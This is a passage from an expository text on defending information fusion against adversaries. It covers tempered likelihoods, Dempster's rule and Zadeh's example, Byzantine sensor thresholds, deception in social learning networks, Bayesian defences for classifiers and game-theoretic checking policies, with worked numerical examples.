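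Carreau and colleagues' attack changed the exponents of selected records, whereas tempering applies the same exponent, η, to every record. In the mountain pass example, three reports with a ratio of 4 each gave odds of 64 to 1. Tempering with η at 0.5 reduces these to 8 to 1. If two of the reports are copies of the third, the correct odds are 4 to 1, so the driver is still overconfident, but much less so. If all three are independent, tempering halves the weight of the evidence, and the driver needs six reports to reach 64 to 1.

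Tempering does not limit what an adversary can achieve. When η is 0.5, the adversary can cancel its effect by sending twice as many copies, and a single report with a ratio of a million still counts as 1,000. A cap on the ratio gives firmer protection, and the analyst can set one by allowing for the chance that a source is worthless. In the Calais example, a 20 per cent chance of enemy control kept the ratio from exceeding 5 however many agents reported. But a cap on each input does little if the adversary can keep adding inputs, so the analyst also needs provenance records or a random choice of sources.

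### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

Some fusion systems use Dempster-Shafer theory instead of ordinary probabilities. Each source divides a total belief of 1 among sets of options, so it can express partial ignorance. *Trust and Independence Aware Decision Fusion in Distributed Networks* (Wang, Cho and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an observer who sees a military vehicle and assigns 0.4 to "tank", 0.2 to "armoured car", 0.1 to "utility vehicle" and 0.2 to "tank or armoured car". The remaining 0.1 goes to the set of all three, which means "don't know".

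Dempster's rule combines two independent sources, each of which divides a total belief of 1 among sets of options. The rule multiplies each belief from one source by each belief from the other and assigns the product to the options that the two sets share. If the sets share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict, whose total is K, and divides the remaining products by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

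The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed how badly this can go wrong with an example in which two doctors examine a patient. One is almost sure of meningitis and the other of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1 per cent chance. The last column of the table shows the result when the system first moves 1 per cent of each doctor's belief to "don't know".

| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Dempster's rule | Dempster's rule with 1% doubt |
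|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.490 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.490 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

The doctors' beliefs overlap only on the tumour, where the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the rule assigns a belief of 1 to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

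The arithmetic is defensible if both doctors are infallible, because each has ruled out the other's diagnosis. Bayes' rule would give the same answer from the same zeros. The mistake is to treat two sources as infallible when they contradict each other. An adversary can exploit this with a single source. If that source assigns no belief to either the truth or "don't know", the combined belief in the truth is zero, however many honest sources support it.

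*Credible fusion of evidence in distributed system subject to cyberattacks* (Ma and Liang, 2024) divides the proposed repairs into new combination rules and methods that adjust the evidence before combining it. The Transferable Belief Model, which Wang and colleagues use, has a new rule that skips the division and keeps the conflict as a warning. In Zadeh's example, this leaves 0.0001 on the tumour and 0.9999 on conflict. The warning helps only if somebody acts on it, because the tumour is still the only diagnosis with any belief, and a system that must choose a diagnosis will choose it, though with very low confidence.

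Discounting adjusts the evidence before combining it, as in the last column of the table. Even 1 per cent of doubt removes the absurd result, but it makes the answer slightly less certain when the sources are reliable. Wang and colleagues set the discount for each report from its age, its completeness and the trustworthiness of the nodes that handled it. They also discount reports whose paths overlap. If two reports each passed through four processing nodes and had three of them in common, the later report keeps only a quarter of its weight. In their simulations, the discounts led to more correct decisions than fusion without them, but they assumed that nodes could not falsify the record of a report's path.

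Ma and Liang instead average the sources' beliefs, then use Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself. If the two doctors count equally, the average is 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour. The combined result is just under 0.5 each for meningitis and concussion, and 0.0002 for the tumour. With more sources, the method gives more weight to those that are close to the answer the evidence currently favours. This reduces the influence of a lone liar, but if most of the sources are lying together, it reduces the influence of the honest ones.

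### How many liars make the reports worthless

For yes-or-no reports, one can calculate exactly how many sensors must send false data to make the reports useless. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, considered a fusion centre that asks many sensors whether a signal is present. The centre knows what share α (alpha) of the sensors is Byzantine, meaning able to send false data, but not which ones. The reports become useless when each has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally probable whether or not the signal is present.

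Suppose every sensor reads the signal correctly 80 per cent of the time. An honest sensor's report is right 80 per cent of the time, and a Byzantine sensor that inverts its own reading is right 20 per cent of the time. A report from an unknown sensor is therefore right with probability

0.8 × (1 − α) + 0.2 × α = 0.8 − 0.6α

This probability equals one half, the accuracy of a coin toss, when α is 0.5. The threshold does not depend on the sensors' 80 per cent accuracy. For sensors with accuracy p, the probability is p − (2p − 1)α, which also equals one half at α = 0.5.

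Fewer liars are enough if they know the truth, because they can then be wrong every time. Only honest sensors supply correct reports, and the condition becomes

0.8 × (1 − α) = 0.5

which gives α = 0.375, or 37.5 per cent. For sensors with accuracy p, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p). It is 44 per cent for sensors that are right 90 per cent of the time, but only 17 per cent for sensors that are right 60 per cent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* gives a threshold of 50 per cent for liars who know the truth as well, but under the assumptions here that is correct only if honest sensors never make mistakes.

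An adversary that controls more sensors than it needs should not lie all the time, since the centre can learn from sources that are usually wrong. If 80 per cent of the sensors are Byzantine, they make the reports worthless by inverting 62.5 per cent of their readings.

Sensors that give false readings do considerable harm even when their share is below the threshold. If 30 per cent of the sensors invert their readings, reports are right only 62 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote needs roughly eight times as many sensors to be as reliable as it would be without the inversions.

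When nobody attacks, a simple majority vote loses no accuracy if all the sensors are equally accurate, but it can let poor sensors outvote a good one. If one sensor is right 95 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of the three is right about 82 per cent of the time. The fusion centre would do better to rely on the good sensor alone, but an adversary would then need to control only that sensor.

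### Finding the Byzantine sensors

A centre that makes many decisions can try to identify which sensors are sending false reports. It usually takes a provisional vote on each question, counts how often each sensor disagreed with the result, discards the sensors that disagreed most, and takes the vote again. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes such a scheme for radios that vote on whether a frequency is free. When fewer than 40 per cent of the radios were hostile, the scheme could exclude them with a probability above 95 per cent, and it hardly ever excluded an honest one.

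The best possible rule uses every sensor's reports. It weights each combination of honest and hostile sensors by its probability and chooses the most probable answers. Kallas (2024), in *Deep Learning for Resilient Adversarial Decision Fusion in Byzantine Networks*, compares the error rates of several rules for 20 sensors that judge four questions together. Honest sensors are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

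| Hostile sensors | Majority vote | Discarding suspects | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 of 20 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Exactly 8 of 20 | 12.5% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Exactly 9 of 20 | 27.9% | 18.6% | 5.5% |
| Each with a 30% chance | 7.3% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Each with a 45% chance | 36.2% | 34.4% | 33.1% |

The third and fifth rows both have nine hostile sensors on average, yet the best rule makes six times as many errors in the fifth. In that row the number varies, and about a quarter of the time more than half the sensors are hostile. The centre then has no way to tell an honest minority from a dishonest one. A firm limit on the number of hostile sensors reduces errors much more than a longer record of their behaviour does. When the centre judged ten questions together instead of four, the best rule's error rate with a 30 per cent chance of hostility fell only from 3.5 to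 3.3 per cent.

Kallas also trained a neural network to do the fusion and reports no errors in any of these five situations. No method can beat the best possible rule under the same conditions, so the network was probably tested under different ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network would resist a real attack better.

Adversaries can also evade detection with a "hit-and-run" attack, in which a sensor estimates how suspicious it looks, lies while it is safe, and then reports honestly until its reputation recovers. A centre could exclude suspects permanently, but it would then lose honest sensors that had a temporary fault. Comparing sensors with the provisional vote also fails once the liars can swing that vote, because the honest sensors then seem to be the ones that disagree, as happened with X's filter for hostile raters.

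### Adversaries with no information of their own

Many networks have no fusion centre. Instead, people or machines exchange beliefs with their neighbours and gradually come to agree. *Deception in Social Learning* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021) examines when adversaries can make such a network believe the wrong one of two possible states of the world.

In their model, each agent repeatedly makes an observation, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and then takes a weighted geometric average of its own belief and its neighbours'. The adversaries don't know the true state, and they follow the same procedure but interpret their observations using false likelihoods. The whole network eventually becomes certain of the wrong state if the adversaries' average push towards it exceeds the honest agents' average push towards the truth. Each agent's push is weighted by its centrality, a measure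 of its influence on the network, so a few well-connected adversaries can outweigh many honest agents at the edges.

Ntemos and colleagues proved that adversaries whose own observations are uninformative can't mislead the network in both states. An observation is uninformative if it has the same probabilities in either state, like a reading from a broken thermometer. Let R be the adversaries' average push towards state 2. They can mislead the network when state 1 is true only if R is positive and larger than the honest agents' push, and when state 2 is true only if R is negative. R can't meet both conditions, because uninformative observations make it the same in both states.

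This protects less than it may seem to, because an adversary who always wants the same conclusion, such as a company that wants people to think its product is safe, needs no information about the truth. It only has to push in one direction, which does no harm when that direction happens to be right.

Even a single adversary can mislead the network, whichever of the two states is true, if its observations are informative and it knows enough about the honest agents. It does this by reversing the meaning of its observations and exaggerating them. Suppose ten agents have equal influence and each observes the true state correctly 80 per cent of the time, so that an honest observation has a likelihood ratio of 4. One adversary can outweigh the other nine by treating each of its observations as evidence for the opposite state with a ratio above 4⁹, or about 262,000.

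This attack works because the procedure doesn't limit how strong an agent can claim its evidence to be. If no observation could count for more than 4 to 1, adversaries of this kind would need more than half of the network's total influence. An honest majority is therefore much more useful when the system also limits what each member can contribute. However, an honest agent with overwhelming evidence would then need many rounds to convince the others.

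### Including the adversary in the model

The filters in the spam experiments treated an innocent word as evidence of legitimate mail because old spam seldom contained it. A filter that models the spammer considers what the message may have looked like before the spammer changed it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) gives the general rule for attacks that alter only malicious items. For spam, the probability of the received message x′ is

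P(x′ | spam) = sum over possible originals x of P(spammer turns x into x′) × P(x | spam)

The filter uses this probability in place of the one it learned from old spam, and leaves the probability for legitimate mail unchanged.

Suppose "agenda" appears in 20 per cent of legitimate messages and 2 per cent of old spam. Its likelihood ratio for spam is then 0.1, so its presence is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If the filter's owner thinks spammers now add the word to one in five of the spam messages that lack it, its estimated probability in spam rises to 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98, or about 22 per cent, and the ratio rises to about 1.1. The word is then almost useless as evidence, and adding it no longer helps the spammer.

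Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, show how to estimate the spammer's part of this formula without knowing exactly what the adversary wants. The defender represents the adversary's aims and beliefs as probability distributions and simulates many attacks:

1. Draw a plausible original item and decide at random, using the ordinary classifier's probabilities, whether it is malicious.
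2. If it is malicious, draw a possible set of aims and beliefs for the adversary, and work out which change would serve them best.
3. Keep the original if the changed version closely resembles the item that actually arrived.
4. Repeat this, and average the classifier's predictions for all the originals kept.

They tested the method on computer programs that were either harmless or one of three types of malware. The classifier used 76 yes-or-no features of each program, and the adversary could change one. An ordinary classifier was right 68 per cent of the time without an attack and 52 per cent under attack. The new method raised accuracy under attack to 66 per cent. A cruder version, which assumed that every program one change away was an equally likely original, stayed at 52 per cent, so the details of the adversary's behaviour mattered. However, the defender's distributions were centred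 on the simulated adversary's true aims and beliefs, an advantage that a real defender would not have.

### The adversarial channel

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends this approach from classification to numerical predictions. It represents the adversary as a channel, a probability distribution p(x′ | x) over the inputs the system might receive when the true input is x. The defender can use the channel in two ways.

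One method is to reason backwards from each input to what it might have been before an adversary changed it. In its simplest form, the system compares the received input x′ with every training example x and averages its predictions for the examples, weighting each in proportion to p(x′ | x), the probability that the adversary would turn x into x′. This is slow because the system must keep all its training data and compare every new input with it.

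The other method is to simulate attacks while training the model. Engineers have long done this with worst-case attacks, which is called adversarial training. Arce and colleagues instead draw the attacks at random from the channel, so that the model is trained on many different ones. Training takes longer, but the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

They tested both of them on handwritten digits, on predicting wine quality scores, and on the energy efficiency of buildings. The table shows results for a strong attack that adjusts the input in 50 small steps. The error is the typical difference between the predicted and actual scores.

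| Defence | Digits correct, no attack | Digits correct, attack | Wine error, no attack | Wine error, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.75 | 15.19 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 0.76 | 6.46 |
| Training on a random mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| Training on attacks from a neural network | 96% | 60% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Reasoning backwards from each input | 89% | 81% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

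Reasoning backwards protected the digits best, but it lowered accuracy by seven percentage points when there was no attack. Training on random attacks barely reduced accuracy on clean digits, provided that half the training examples were clean. When the researchers trained a model only on attacks from the neural network, its accuracy on clean digits fell to 59 per cent.

The comparison with conventional training somewhat favours the new methods. The conventional version trained only on single-step attacks and might have done better if trained on stronger ones. The mixture also included attacks of the type used in the test. The neural network did not use any fixed method of attack, so its 60 per cent is better evidence that such training can protect against unfamiliar attacks.

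Measuring accuracy alone also misses some of the harm these defences do. On the building data, the two training methods made no larger errors than the undefended model when there was no attack, but their probabilities were worse. A standard penalty for giving the true value too little probability rose from 0.64 to 1.50 for the mixture, 1.75 for the neural network and 6.09 for reasoning backwards. This matters when a fusion system passes its probabilities to a later stage.

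Gallego et al. and Arce et al. both assume that the training data are clean, so their methods cover only attacks on the inputs to a trained model. They would not help the regulator in the radon example, where the developer removed records before the analysis. In principle, the regulator could average over all the surveys that the developer might have cut down to the 912 records the regulator received. But the regulator would need a probability for every set of records the developer might have deleted, without knowing what those records contained.

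### A model of the adversary is another assumption

An adversary who learns what the defender expects can change tactics. Suppose the spam filter's owner assumes that spammers add "agenda" to half of the messages that lack it. The word's likelihood ratio rises to about 2.6, so the filter now treats it as a sign of spam. Spammers can then switch to other innocent words, leaving the filter to block legitimate messages about meetings. The malware experiment shows a milder failure, in which a poor model of the adversary gave no protection.

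Spreading the probability over many kinds of attack reduces this danger but does not remove it, because the adversary can look for attacks to which the defender gave little probability. With game theory, the defender can instead list what the adversary could do, without predicting what it will do, and choose the rule whose worst result is least bad. Even an adversary who knows this rule cannot make the result worse than the defender has already allowed for.

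Suppose a fusion centre can verify only one of two sources each day. A false report from source A does 3 units of damage if nobody checks it, and a false report from B does 1 unit. If the centre always checks A, the adversary will attack B and do 1 unit of damage a day. If it tosses a coin, the adversary will attack A and do 1.5 units a day on average. The best policy is to check A on a random 75 per cent of days and B on the rest. An attack on A then does 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 units on average, and an attack on B does 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The centre can publish these percentages, as long as it keeps each day's choice secret until the reports are in. X's random choice of raters works on the same principle.

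Sometimes the defender does not need to randomise. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes a game in which a centre must detect an abnormal state while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. The adversary can alter the observations by a limited amount, and does so only when the state is abnormal. For large networks, the centre has one rule that is best whatever the adversary does, and knowing which sensors were under attack would not improve it. Other games have no such rule. For example, when exactly eight of the 20 sensors in the earlier table are hostile, both the centre and the adversary have to randomise.

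Preparing for the worst case is wasteful against a less capable opponent. If the adversary in the example attacked only source A, the centre could prevent all the damage by checking A every day, while the cautious policy would still lose 0.75 units a day. Gallego and colleagues raise the more basic objection that game theory usually assumes each side knows the other's options and aims, but in security both sides try to hide them.

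The game also rests on assumptions, but some of them are easier to check. A grid operator may not know which error an intruder wants to cause, but can find out which meters an intruder could reach. The guarantee then covers every attack that uses only those meters, but not one that changes the operator's record of the grid's layout, unless the operator also listed that as something an intruder could do.
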